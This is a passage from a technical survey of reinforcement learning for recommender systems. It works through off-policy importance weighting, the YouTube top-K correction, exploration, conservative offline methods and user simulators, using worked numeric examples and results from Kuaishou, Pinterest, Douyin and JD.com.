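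The live system matches videos to a list of numbers from the policy, as PrefRec does, rather than setting ranking weights as RLUR does. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of four systems, again without stating the traffic share. They trained each reinforcement learning model for a couple of days, then stopped updating it and measured the results within one day. The table shows changes relative to the platform's usual supervised ranking model.

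| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted sum of responses | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interaction policy alone | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method raised watch time, shares and downloads by enough to meet the researchers' thresholds for significance (0.1% for watch time and 1% for interactions), and its loss of comments was below the threshold. It did better on all four measures than training on one weighted sum. The result supports using separate critics and staged training, but a test within a single day cannot detect an effect on whether people return.

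### Replacing the critic with a satisfaction model

Search gives a critic even less to work with than a feed. On Kuaishou, clicks and other positive interactions are about a tenth as dense in search as in the feed, and users' search histories are about a hundred times shorter. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, dispense with the critic and train a model to predict how satisfied a user will be with a page of search results. The reward it learns to predict is

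r = (1 − reformulated) × [0.5 × exp(−g/T) + 0.5 × returned]

Here "reformulated" is 1 if the user follows up with a related query, which suggests the first search failed, and 0 otherwise. "Returned" is 1 if the user searches again the next day. The gap g is the time until the next query divided by the user's typical gap, and T controls how quickly the reward falls as g grows. With T = 1, a user who waits the typical time and searches again the next day produces a reward of 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 = 0.68. If the next query is a reformulation, the reward is 0.

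For each search, the policy samples up to 32 sets of ranking weights. The satisfaction model scores the page that each set would produce, and the system adds a reward for engagement and penalties for irrelevant results. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the sets that beat the group's average. An additional term compares each search's average with the averages for other searches in the same training batch. The calculation uses no estimate of a later state's value, so the targets cannot grow out of control as they can in Q-learning. In MDP terms, SaFRO is a contextual bandit whose reward includes early signs that the user will return.

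In a two-month test on 10% of Kuaishou's search traffic, Zhou and colleagues compared SaFRO with an actor-critic system that optimised engagement. With SaFRO, users reformulated 0.319% fewer queries, the click rate rose by 0.136% and watch time rose by 0.611%. Retention was also higher, by a statistically significant margin that widened over the 60 days, though the researchers show its size only on a graph. Because the two systems used different rewards and different algorithms, the test does not show that removing the critic helped. In offline tests, dropping the satisfaction reward sharply reduced simulated retention, so the choice of reward probably accounts for much of the gain.

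### Following one viewer and one author

Spotify simplified long-term value by following one listener's relationship with one podcast. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for viewers and video authors at Kuaishou, but with Q-learning. Each step in its method, RLIV-UA, runs from one interaction between a viewer and an author to their next, however much later. The action is a weight that raises or lowers the author's items in the ranking.

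Separate critics estimate the future value of clicks, proper views, follows and gifts (virtual presents that viewers buy for live streamers). Clicks occur in about 3% of cases and gifts in only 0.01%. The critics share part of their network, so the more frequent clicks help the system learn a representation that is also useful for predicting gifts.

Because the gaps are long and Kuaishou stores only a limited history for each user, the researchers could match an interaction with the previous one between the same pair only 47% of the time. They therefore trained a model to predict the next state from the current one, so the critics can learn even from a pair's first interaction. Errors in these predictions introduce errors in the Q-values, for which Li and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this factor is 100, so the guarantee is loose unless the predictions are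 very accurate.

Several features limit instability. Each critic has two networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which counters overestimation. Slowly changing copies of the networks supply the training targets, as in SlateQ. The critic also splits its estimate into the immediate reward and everything after it. It learns the immediate part by ordinary supervised training, so real feedback keeps its influence even when the predicted future value is much larger. In a simulator, training runs varied much less when they included this supervised part.

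From July to October 2024, Li and colleagues tested RLIV-UA on the live-streaming feed of the Kwai app, with 20% of users, more than 20 million people, in the treatment group. Total revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13.43% to 60.31%), and streamers gained 8.28% more new followers (0.91% to 14.38%). Without the model that predicts the next state, revenue rose by 15.21%. The intervals for the two versions overlap, so the evidence that this component matters is weaker than the difference suggests. The revenue figures also need some caution because the method described for calculating the intervals should centre them on the estimates, but some are far from centred. For example, one simpler version has an estimate of 11.90% and an interval from 5.48% to 32.32%.

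On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where 20% of users received the new system in November and December 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. In the simulator, RLIV-UA had produced more than six times the watch time of a conventional ranking model. The production system was a stronger baseline than the one in the simulator, but such a large gap also suggests that the simulated users were much easier to influence than real people.

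## Learning the policy directly and reweighting the logs

Policy-gradient methods adjust the recommendation probabilities directly instead of deriving a policy from Q-values. Chen and colleagues chose this approach for the YouTube system they described in 2019 because value estimates from neural networks can diverge, while policy gradients stay fairly stable if each update is small. But the basic method needs data from the policy it is training, and a platform's logs come from older policies.

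### From rewards to a gradient

Suppose first that every user is in the same state and that item a earns an average reward of r(a). The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Its average reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a), where the sum runs over all items. The gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise J fastest:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

The system can't compute this sum, because it covers the whole catalogue and most of the rewards are unknown. A fact from calculus helps: ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). Replacing ∇π(a) with π(a) ∇ log π(a) gives

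∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a) = E[r ∇ log π(a)]

This is an average over items that the policy itself recommends. The system can therefore estimate the gradient by recommending items according to π, recording each reward and averaging r ∇ log π(a). The method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In a session with several steps, the return from each step onward takes the place of the reward:

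∇J = E[Σ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

with the sum over the steps of the session. (The exact gradient also multiplies the term for step t by γᵗ, which many implementations leave out.)

Recommenders usually give each item a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes π(a) proportional to the exponential of item a's score. After item a earns reward r, REINFORCE raises its score by αr(1 − π(a)), where α is the learning rate, and lowers the score of every other item b by αrπ(b). Suppose three videos have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the system shows the third, and the user watches for 10 minutes, so r = 10. With α = 0.01, the third video's score rises by 0.08, while the others fall by 0.05 and 0.03.

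Even a poor video becomes more likely to be recommended if the user watches any of it. Good videos come out ahead only because their probabilities rise more, which makes learning slow and noisy. A common remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward, so that below-average results lower an item's probability. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and changing every reward by the same amount favours no item. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) derive the constant that makes the gradient least noisy, and it sped up learning substantially in their simulations. In an actor-critic method, the critic provides a baseline that depends on the state.

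### Making the log stand in for the new policy

If the data come from a logging policy β, the average is over the wrong items. Importance weights correct this by multiplying and dividing by β(a):

Σ π(a) r(a) = Σ β(a) [π(a)/β(a)] r(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the log, with each reward multiplied by the importance weight π(a)/β(a). The same reweighting lets a system estimate the REINFORCE gradient from old data.

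In the earlier ten-item example, item i earns a reward of i and the old system favours the worst items, so the average logged reward is 4. A policy that showed all ten equally often would earn 5.5. Under that policy, item 10 has a weight of 0.1/(1/55) = 5.5, because the old system rarely showed it, and item 1 has a weight of 0.55. Multiplying each logged reward by its item's weight and averaging the results gives the correct value of 5.5 without running the new policy.

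Training on this log without weights produces a policy that shows each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old system showed it. The weights cancel out the old system's frequencies. When Chen and colleagues simulated the example, the weighted version learned to show item 10 every time.

### How the weights get out of hand

The exact weight for the gradient at step t is the product of the ratios for every step in the session. The ratios for earlier steps adjust for how often each policy would reach the state at step t, the ratio for step t adjusts for the choice itself, and the ratios for later steps adjust for the recommendations that produced the rest of the return. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

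Suppose the old system picks between two videos at random at every step, and the new policy always picks the first. A ten-step session then gets a weight of 1,024 if the old system picked the first video every time, and 0 otherwise. These weights average 1, so the estimate is right on average. But only about one session in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and a log of 1,000 sessions has a 38% chance of containing no such session. Practical systems therefore use estimates that vary less but have some bias, an error that more data would not remove.

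The most drastic remedy is to keep only the current step's ratio, π(aₜ | sₜ)/β(aₜ | sₜ), as the YouTube system does. Training then concentrates on the states that users reached under the old system, and the returns reflect what the old system recommended next. In the feed with two types of item, where the old system shows type A nine times in ten, the logged returns average 18.4 minutes for A and 21.1 for B, the same values that SARSA learns. B still has the higher return, but by much less than if the system went on showing B. Training can also miss good choices entirely. If the old system never followed the first episode of a series with the second, the logged returns will understate the first episode's value. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting loss of reward is at most proportional to the average difference between the two policies' probabilities, so the approximation is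 safest when the new policy is close to the old one.

Even a single ratio can be huge if the old system rarely made that choice, so many systems cap the ratios, replacing π/β with the smaller of π/β and a constant c. The cap biases training against items the old system rarely showed. In the ten-item example, a policy that always shows item 10 needs a weight of 55 for it. With a cap of e³, about 20, training settles on a mixture of 41% item 10 and 59% item 9. That mixture earns 9.4 instead of 10, a small loss if the cap prevents a few lucky rewards from dominating training.

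A third remedy, normalisation, divides each weight by their total. With full data the weights should average 1, so dividing by their actual average corrects for a log that happens to contain too many or too few heavily weighted choices. But in a small log, the result is biased towards the old policy. With a single logged recommendation, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the reward the old system earned. Gupta and colleagues point out that this bias vanishes only as the log grows.

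Normalisation also stops a policy's estimate from rising just because its average weight exceeds 1. With the ordinary weighted estimate, this can happen when all rewards are positive and the policy gives more probability to whatever the log happens to contain. Adding the same amount to every reward increases the gain from doing this, although it doesn't change which items are best. The normalised estimate rises by exactly the amount added, whatever the policy.

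### When nobody recorded the old probabilities

Calculating importance weights requires β, which most platforms never recorded. YouTube's logs came from a mixture of recommenders. Many were outside the researchers' control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict which video the mixture would show a user in a given state, and used its predictions as β.

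This works even if every recommender in the mixture is deterministic. If one recommender always shows a cooking video to users in a certain state, another always shows them a football video, and the log contains equal numbers of each, the estimated probability of each video is one half. The same applies to a single recommender that changes over time. The estimate can still be wrong if something missing from the state affected the choice, as in the earlier example of televisions and phones.

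Estimated logging probabilities can work better than the true ones. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (2018) shows that fitting a model of the logging policy to the log gives a less variable result in large samples, if the model can represent the true policy. Suppose the old system chose between two videos by tossing a fair coin, and the first came up six times in ten recommendations. For a policy that always shows the first video, the true probabilities give those six a weight of 2 each, so the weights average 1.2 over all ten recommendations. The estimated probability of 0.6 gives them a weight of 1.67 each, and the average is exactly 1, because the estimate corrects for the first video coming up more often than expected.

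The advantage disappears if the model is wrong, and multiplying ratios compounds small errors. If the model puts each logged choice's probability 10% too low, each ratio is 11% too high, and the product of ten ratios is almost three times its correct value. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that this kind of bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

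### The YouTube recommender

Reinforcement learning controlled only part of what people saw on YouTube, because the system Chen and colleagues built was one of many candidate generators. It chose from millions of videos, and a separate model then ranked its suggestions with those of the other generators for the home page and the panel beside each video.

The system's recurrent network summarises the user's history as a list of numbers. Every video has its own list. The system multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results to get the video's score for the softmax. Computing the softmax exactly would mean scoring every video for every user, so training approximates it with a sample of videos. When somebody opens the app, a fast search finds the videos whose lists best match the user's.

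The model that estimates the logging policy is a second softmax on the same network. It learns from every video shown, including those that users ignored, because otherwise it would estimate what people click instead of what the system recommends. The main policy learns only from videos with some reward, since a reward of zero produces no update. Training the second softmax does not change the network's shared summary of the user, so predicting the old system's choices does not interfere with learning the new policy. Two separate networks used more computing power and performed no better.

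The platform collected feedback every few hours, and the model went through many updates before engineers deployed a new version, so even data from the previous version were slightly out of date. A common solution in robotics is to change the policy a little, collect new data and repeat. Chen and colleagues argue that this suits recommendation poorly, because videos and users' tastes change too fast for small steps, and collecting feedback on so many items is slow.

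### Recommending a set of videos

REINFORCE trains a policy to choose one item, but the YouTube system suggests many at once. A policy trained to make the best single recommendation puts nearly all its probability on the best video and no longer distinguishes a good second choice from a bad one.

To adapt the method, Chen and colleagues assume that a user interacts with at most one video from the set, and that a video's return does not depend on what else is in the set. SlateQ makes similar assumptions. They also treat the set as the result of drawing K times from the policy and removing duplicates. Video a is missing only if all K draws miss it, so its probability of appearing is

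1 − (1 − π(a | s))ᴷ

This probability should replace π(a | s) in the REINFORCE gradient. By the chain rule, the change amounts to multiplying the existing update by the derivative of the new probability with respect to the old one:

multiplier = K(1 − π(a | s))ᴷ⁻¹

The importance weight stays the same. The multiplier depends on how likely the policy already is to choose the video. For K = 16:

| Probability in one draw | Probability of being in the set | Multiplier |
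|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 17% | 95% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |

A promising video with a low probability therefore has its probability raised much more strongly than in the one-item version. Once the video is almost certain to appear, further increases shrink towards zero, and other good videos can gain probability.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten items, where one had a reward of 10, one had 9 and the other eight had 1. The policy drew two items, and a repeated item counted only once. The one-item method put almost all its probability on the best item, while the top-K method also gave a large share to the second. The top-K objective is highest when the best item has a probability of about 53% and the second 47%. Two draws from that policy give an average total reward of 14.3, compared with 10 for a policy that draws the best item twice.

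### The live tests at YouTube

The researchers tested each change against the production system at the time, using the same reward for both. Each successful change became part of the baseline for later tests.

| Change | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Examples weighted only by reward | Videos viewed +0.53%, no significant change in viewing time |
| Top-K correction with K = 16 | Importance weights for one item | Viewing time +0.85%, videos viewed −0.16% |
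| K = 1 | K = 16 | Viewing time −0.66% |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | Viewing time −0.35% |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | Viewing time +0.15% |
| K = 32 | K = 16 | Similar viewing time |
| Cap raised from e³ to e⁵ (about 148) | Cap of e³ | Viewing time −0.52% |

Importance weights nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the old model's top ranks, but people did not watch for longer until the top-K correction was added. That gain is unusually well supported, because setting K back to 1, which restores the one-item method, removed most of it. The cap on the weights matters almost as much as the correction. Chen and colleagues suggest that with a looser cap, the policy can learn too much from a few choices that happened to earn high rewards. They also tried normalisation and a penalty for moving away from the logging policy, but neither improved on capping.

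*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the percentages can't be added up to give a total benefit, because each test had a different starting point. The tests also can't show whether planning ahead was worthwhile, because both versions in every test optimised the same long-term reward. The gains come from correcting the data and choosing sets, and a system that optimised only immediate responses might have gained from the same corrections.

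The tests may have overstated how much the corrections help after launch. Few users received each new version, so nearly all its training data came from the version it was tested against. Once a policy runs on the whole platform, more of the log comes from its own recent choices, so the ratios move closer to 1 and there is less to correct.

### What weighting cannot recover

The logs contain no responses to reweight for items without support, which are those the old system had no chance of showing. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that the estimate misses exactly the reward the new policy would earn from these items. Suppose a policy shows familiar items 80% of the time, for an average reward of 5, and an unsupported item 20% of the time, for a reward of 10. Its true average is 6, but the weighted log gives 4 because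 it leaves out the reward from the unsupported item.

With positive rewards, this discourages the policy from trying anything new. With negative rewards, such as penalties for videos that users abandon, it pushes the policy towards items with no data, because an item that never appears in the log counts as 0, which is higher than any penalty. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that existing methods can fail catastrophically in such conditions. They study three ways to limit the damage: forbidding items without support, predicting their rewards from other data, and restricting training to policies that stay within the log's support.

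An estimated logging policy can hide the fact that the old system never showed some videos. A softmax gives every video a probability above zero, so all the ratios look valid. Videos that the old system rarely showed are almost as much of a problem. If it showed a video to one user in a million, that video may need a weight in the hundreds of thousands, and a cap of 20 removes nearly all of it.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for new posts at Pinterest, which the ranking model can underestimate and so rarely show. The paper concludes that neither off-policy correction alone nor repeating the few available examples in training is enough, and that the system has to show more new posts.

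### Letting the policy explore

The simplest way to explore is to choose a small share of recommendations completely at random. Chen and colleagues ruled this out for YouTube because it would probably have produced inappropriate suggestions. Instead, they sampled some videos according to the policy's probabilities, so that promising but lower-ranked videos would sometimes appear.

The system divides every score by a temperature, T, before the softmax, and a higher T makes the draws more random. If two videos score 2 and 1, the first has an 88% chance of being drawn at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1 and 62% at T = 2. To limit computation and risk, the system first finds the M highest-scoring videos, where M is much larger than the number it needs to suggest. It always suggests the top few of these and draws the remaining suggestions from the others.

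At T = 1, serving these draws instead of the top-scoring videos made no significant difference to viewing time, so exploration did little harm. But the test left training unchanged, so the model could not benefit from the data from exploration. A second test therefore divided users into three groups.

| Share of users | How the system chose videos | Which model learned from their responses |
|---|---|---|
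| 90% | Top-scoring videos | Both |
| 5% | Top-scoring videos | The model without exploration |
| 5% | Draws from the policy | The model with exploration |

Each model learned from 95% of users, so both had the same amount of data. The only difference in training was that about one nineteenth of the second model's data came from people who received exploratory suggestions. Viewing time was 0.07% higher in the group with exploration, which was statistically significant. This is a net gain, because it already includes any viewing time lost when the same people received less certain suggestions. Chen and colleagues expected a larger benefit once exploration reached all users.

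Drawing from the policy has a limitation, however. It favours videos with high scores, whether or not the system has much evidence about them, and it never reaches videos outside the top M. Pinterest uses a bonus for uncertainty instead. In its simplest version, a post's ranking score rises by

c / √(1 + k × n)

where n is the number of times the post has appeared so far, c sets the size of the bonus and k sets how fast it shrinks. With k = 0.01, the bonus halves after 300 appearances and falls to a tenth after 9,900. A more elaborate version also considers how unusual a post's features are compared with the training data. On the pages that suggest related posts, it raised engagement with new posts by a further 5.8% over the simple bonus.

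Pinterest doesn't explore every new post, because doing so would show people too many poor ones. Gudmundsson and colleagues first use a model to select new posts that look promising. They stop exploring a post once it has enough positive responses, or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low.

### What exploration is worth in the long run

Symbiosis bias can make an ordinary A/B test underestimate the benefit of exploration, because the control group soon benefits from the discoveries too. One solution is to split the catalogue as well as the users, so that each group can discover only the items in its own part. Gudmundsson and colleagues considered this but found it impractical. Pinterest would have to divide many collections of images, videos and products, and users in a small test would see only a small part of the catalogue, which would worsen their experience and make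 their behaviour unrepresentative.

Pinterest measures what new content contributes by comparing two groups of users. One group sees only posts that existed when the test began. The other can also see newer posts, but the system randomly removes an equal number of posts from that group's catalogue so that it doesn't benefit from having more to choose from. In 2025, access to new content raised the number of shopping sessions by 18.5%. The gain for other sessions in North America was less than a fifth as large. Between 2024 and 2025, as Pinterest improved its handling of new posts, the overall gain in successful sessions grew by 24% in North America and by 49% elsewhere. These last two figures show how much the benefit of new content grew, rather than how much use of Pinterest grew.

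The results are good evidence that a recommender needs new material, particularly for shopping, but weaker evidence for exploration itself, because Pinterest also improved its descriptions of new posts and reduced its models' reliance on past popularity over the same period. Better material from merchants could also have raised the benefit without any change to the recommender.

Exploration can also help people find new interests, regardless of what the model learns from it. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) added two kinds of exploration to a REINFORCE recommender on a platform with billions of users. The first rewarded the policy for spreading its probability over more items. The second multiplied a recommendation's return by 4 if the user responded well to a topic absent from their past week of activity.

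In offline tests, strong versions of spreading the probability and rewarding newly discovered topics produced equally varied suggestions. But spreading the probability made suggestions less relevant and reduced the share that were both new to the user and welcome from 3.7% to 3.3%. Rewarding newly discovered topics raised this share to 4.4%. In live tests, spreading the probability did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and the stronger setting did slightly worse. Rewarding newly discovered topics significantly improved that measure and the number of days on which people returned. Over six weeks, the gap in the number of topics people engaged with kept widening.

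In a further version, the network also received information about which items in a user's history had been surprising and welcome. Compared with the topic reward alone, users returned on more days, and significantly more casual users, those active on one to four days in a fortnight, became core users. The researchers show these gains only on graphs, but the results suggest that exploration helps when it leads people to something they like, and that variety alone is not enough. Rewarding suggestions from unfamiliar creators, without requiring a new topic, had no clear effect on enjoyment.

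### Weights that cover several steps

The YouTube method keeps one ratio per recommendation, so the return still depends on what the old system recommended next. In July 2026, Matveev and colleagues proposed keeping several ratios per recommendation. They trained a retrieval model on a public music log with five billion interactions.

The model has two parts, called towers. One is a transformer, a self-attention network like SASRec, which turns the listener's history into a list of numbers. The other turns each track into a similar list, and the track's score is how closely the two lists match. The researchers first trained this model to predict the next recommended track, then froze it and used it as their estimate of the logging policy. The new policy started as an exact copy, which they then trained with REINFORCE.

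The transformer reads up to 512 events in one pass and produces a summary of the listener after every event. It can therefore calculate the ratios for a whole session together, whereas the YouTube system treated each recommendation as a separate training example. The weight for step t is

wₜ = min(c, ρₜ × ρₜ₊₁ × … × ρₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

where ρₜ is the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ)/β(aₜ | sₜ) and n is the number of ratios. The product stops early if the session ends. With n = 1, this is the capped weight from YouTube. The method still leaves out the ratios for earlier steps, so it trains on states as often as they occurred under the old system.

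The additional ratios matter when a track earned a high return because of what followed it. If a listener loved the next five tracks but the new policy would be unlikely to choose them, the one-step weight still credits the first track with the whole return, while the longer product reduces that credit. Very long products offer less benefit because later rewards are discounted and every further ratio adds noise. Matveev and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten steps later counts for 35% of its value. In their tests, using up to ten ratios worked best, although the main estimate of session reward was less than 1% higher than with one ratio.

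Their best cap was 0.5, far below YouTube's cap of about 20. Such a low cap makes sense because the new policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy. Every ratio is then 1, and the cap reduces every weight to 0.5. The update divides by the total weight, so all examples initially count equally, apart from the usual discounting. Later, an example loses influence only if its product of ratios falls below 0.5, and no weight can exceed 0.5. The weights therefore mostly filter out sequences that the new policy would no longer produce, which keeps training stable.

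Gaining this stability means correcting less of the old system's bias. In the ten-item example, one-step weights with a cap of 0.5 would eliminate the worst item but leave the other nine in the same proportions as uncorrected training. The average reward would be 5.7, compared with 5.5 without weights and 9.4 with a cap of 20. A large music catalogue is far noisier, and looser caps made the model worse at retrieving the tracks in the log. However, a cap of 10 did as well as 0.5 on one estimate of session reward, so the evidence for the tighter cap is mixed.

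With the same data and computing time, the policy had higher estimated session rewards than two versions trained to predict the next track. All these results are offline estimates, which depend on models fitted to the same kind of log. No listener has received recommendations from the new policy. Matveev and colleagues plan to check how well such estimates agree with live tests on a short-video platform.

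## Staying close to the data and training on simulated users

Importance weights can correct for how often the earlier system showed an item, but if it never showed the item, there is no data to reweight. A Q-learning network estimates a value for every item, even those with no data. Some of these estimates are far too high, and the policy favours the items with the highest estimates, so it can end up recommending items whose values are overestimated.

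### How taking the maximum selects errors

Q-learning builds its targets from the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose 1,000 items have never appeared in that state, each is truly worth 1, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 will be about 2.6 on average. Q-learning would therefore rank an item worth 1 above an item that the log reliably shows to be worth 2.

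The error then spreads to earlier recommendations. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target for the previous item is too high by 0.9 × 1.6, or about 1.4. If every later state adds an error of the same size, the total overestimate grows to about 14. Double Q-learning helps only if its two networks have different errors, and networks trained on the same log often have similar ones.

A fixed log cannot correct these errors. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the policy can overestimate how much users like items that rarely appear in the log.

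Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, compared training methods on the RC15 and RetailRocket shopping logs, using the same recurrent network for each. With ordinary next-item prediction, the top ten suggestions included the customer's next item 37.9% of the time on RC15 and 26.7% on RetailRocket, compared with 31.3% and 19.7% for deep Q-learning. An unconstrained actor-critic method also fell well short of next-item prediction. This score favours methods that imitate the log, so it may exaggerate these shortfalls.

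### Keeping the policy near logged behaviour

Most offline reinforcement learning deals with overestimation through conservatism, which means discouraging the policy from choosing what the log does not cover. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) does this by taking the maximum only over items that the logging policy β showed often enough:

choose the item with the highest Q(s, a) among those with β(a | s) ≥ δ

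Any threshold δ above zero excludes the 1,000 unseen items. But the system has to estimate β, and it excludes an item just below the threshold no matter how good the item looks.

Xiao and Wang tested five gentler constraints, which change the loss or the reward. The numbers c and α set the strength of each constraint.

| Constraint | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Support | Adds c times the policy's total probability on rarely logged items to the actor's loss |
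| Supervised | Adds −c log π(a \| s), the next-item loss, for each logged item |
| Policy | Trains the actor on the next-item loss, with each logged item weighted by exp[Q(s, a)/c] |
| Reward | Replaces the reward r with r + α log β(a \| s) |
| Dual | Charges the policy α log[π(a \| s)/β(a \| s)] in both the actor's loss and the Q-learning targets |

Under the reward constraint with α = 0.5, an item that the old system showed half the time loses 0.35 from its reward, and one that it showed once in a thousand times loses 3.45. The reward and dual constraints also affect the values of later states, so they discourage a recommendation that looks safe now but leads to states the log does not cover. The other three constraints apply only to the current choice.

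The dual constraint did best, with 42.2% on RC15 and 32.0% on RetailRocket. It beat next-item prediction, so the rewards added something useful to imitation. This result does not show that customers would buy more over time, because the test measured only how well the model predicted the next item they chose.

### Lowering the values of unseen items

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the policy free and makes the value estimates pessimistic instead. In its common form, the loss for each logged step is

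L = [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]² + c[log Σ exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

The first part is the usual Q-learning error. The second lowers the values of all items, especially those with high estimates, and raises the value of the logged item. Suppose a state has one logged item with an estimate of 2 and one unseen item with an estimate of 2.6. The second part lowers the unseen item's estimate and raises the logged item's estimate with equal force, until the Q-learning error offsets this.

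This second part is the same as the next-item loss, with Q-values as the scores. If c is very large, the rewards have no effect on training and the scores reproduce the earlier system's choices. If c is very small, the overestimates return. Designers have to choose a value in between, and they can't reliably check the choice from the log alone.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids asking the network about unseen items in the first place. It trains a separate estimate, V(s), of what a good logged choice is worth in each state, and uses it in place of the maximum. The losses are

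L_V = w[Q(s, a) − V(s)]²

L_Q = [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]²

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ otherwise. Suppose the log contains two items equally often in some state, with values of 1 and 3. At τ = 0.5, V settles at their average, 2. At τ = 0.9, estimates that are too low cost nine times as much as estimates that are too high, so V settles at 2.8. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 3, the value of the best logged item. The policy then learns to imitate logged choices, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds V.

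### Asking for a high return

A decision transformer is a sequence model that learns to predict the logged action from the preceding events and the return that followed, without estimating values. After training, the system supplies a high return as input, and the model produces the kind of action that preceded high returns in the log. Training is ordinary supervised learning, so it involves neither a maximum over value estimates, which would favour overestimated actions, nor targets built from the model's own predictions.

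The weakness is that logged returns don't reliably measure how good a choice was. If some people open an app every evening regardless of what it sends them, useless notifications to those people will have high returns. A logged return also depends on what the old system did next, so a good choice looks poor if bad ones followed it.

A system at Douyin, a Chinese video app with more than a billion users, shows both the appeal of the method and its limits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, describe how the system, STEPS, decides whether and when to send push notifications. One model chooses how long to wait before the system next considers a notification. When that time comes, another decides whether to send it. The return both models receive is

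Rₜ = Σ (rⱼ⁺ − λrⱼ⁻)

where the sum covers the rest of the day, r⁺ rewards the user becoming active, and r⁻ penalises harm such as the user turning notifications off. Training uses many values of λ between 0 and 1 and gives each to the model as an input. Engineers can therefore change the balance between activity and annoyance without retraining.

At first, the timing model predicted roughly the same wait whether the requested return was 0 or 1, because one noisy number had little influence among hundreds of details about the user. The team changed the network so that the return multiplies the description of the user instead of being one more input alongside it. The predicted wait for a return of 0 was then about 1.8 times the wait for a return of 1, close to the ratio in the data.

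The team returned to Q-learning for deciding whether to send. A version that learned values directly from logged returns produced an early gain in a live test that then faded almost to zero. A version that used the best estimated next action kept its gain. Q-learning is much safer here than in a large catalogue because there are only two actions, sending and not sending. In the earlier example, the higher of two estimates would average about 1.3 instead of 2.6. STEPS's predicted values were between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual returns throughout the day.

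STEPS raised users' active days by 0.28% in a 14-day A/B test against Douyin's existing system, which planned each user's notifications the day before. The number of people who turned notifications off fell by 1.9%. Computing costs fell by 79%, mostly because a small model screens out unpromising moments. An earlier kind of decision transformer, which checked at fixed intervals, did slightly worse than the existing system on activity. Conditioning on returns was therefore not enough to improve activity, and STEPS's flexible timing accounts for much of its gain.

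### Practising on simulated users

All the methods so far learn from the steps in the log. A platform can also fit a user simulator, a model that predicts how a user would respond to a recommendation, and train the policy on it. The policy can then try sequences that never occurred, without exposing real people to them, for as many sessions as the available computing power allows.

In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) built an early example, FeedRec, from 17 days of logs at the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their simulator predicts whether a shopper will click on an item, how long they will look at it, whether they will then leave, and how many days later they will return. A Q-learning network trains on a mixture of logged and simulated steps. As the policy changes, the researchers refit the simulator with capped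 importance weights to make it more accurate for the kinds of sessions the new policy would produce.

Ordinary deep Q-learning trained on the same log reached its best estimated performance after about 40 rounds and then quickly got worse, while FeedRec improved and stayed stable.

| Method | Clicks per session | Items viewed per session | Days until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 1.82 | 15.3 | 6.2 |
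| Simulator alone, ranking by predicted click | 2.51 | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| FeedRec, rewarding clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| FeedRec, rewarding early returns | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| FeedRec, rewarding all three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

These figures are estimates from reweighted logs, and they are large enough to call for caution. Shoppers in the data clicked an average of 2.04 times per session, and the estimate for the best policy is nearly twice that. The version trained only to bring people back was also estimated to get many more clicks than the version trained only to get clicks. Long-term rewards may have helped the policy learn, but such a large gap could also come from errors in the estimates.

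### Penalising uncertain predictions

A policy that practises on a simulator can exploit its mistakes, just as Q-learning exploits its own. If the simulator wrongly predicts that everyone will watch a certain obscure video to the end, the policy will learn to show it constantly. Model-based Offline Policy Optimization (MOPO), a general method from 2020, therefore trains on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

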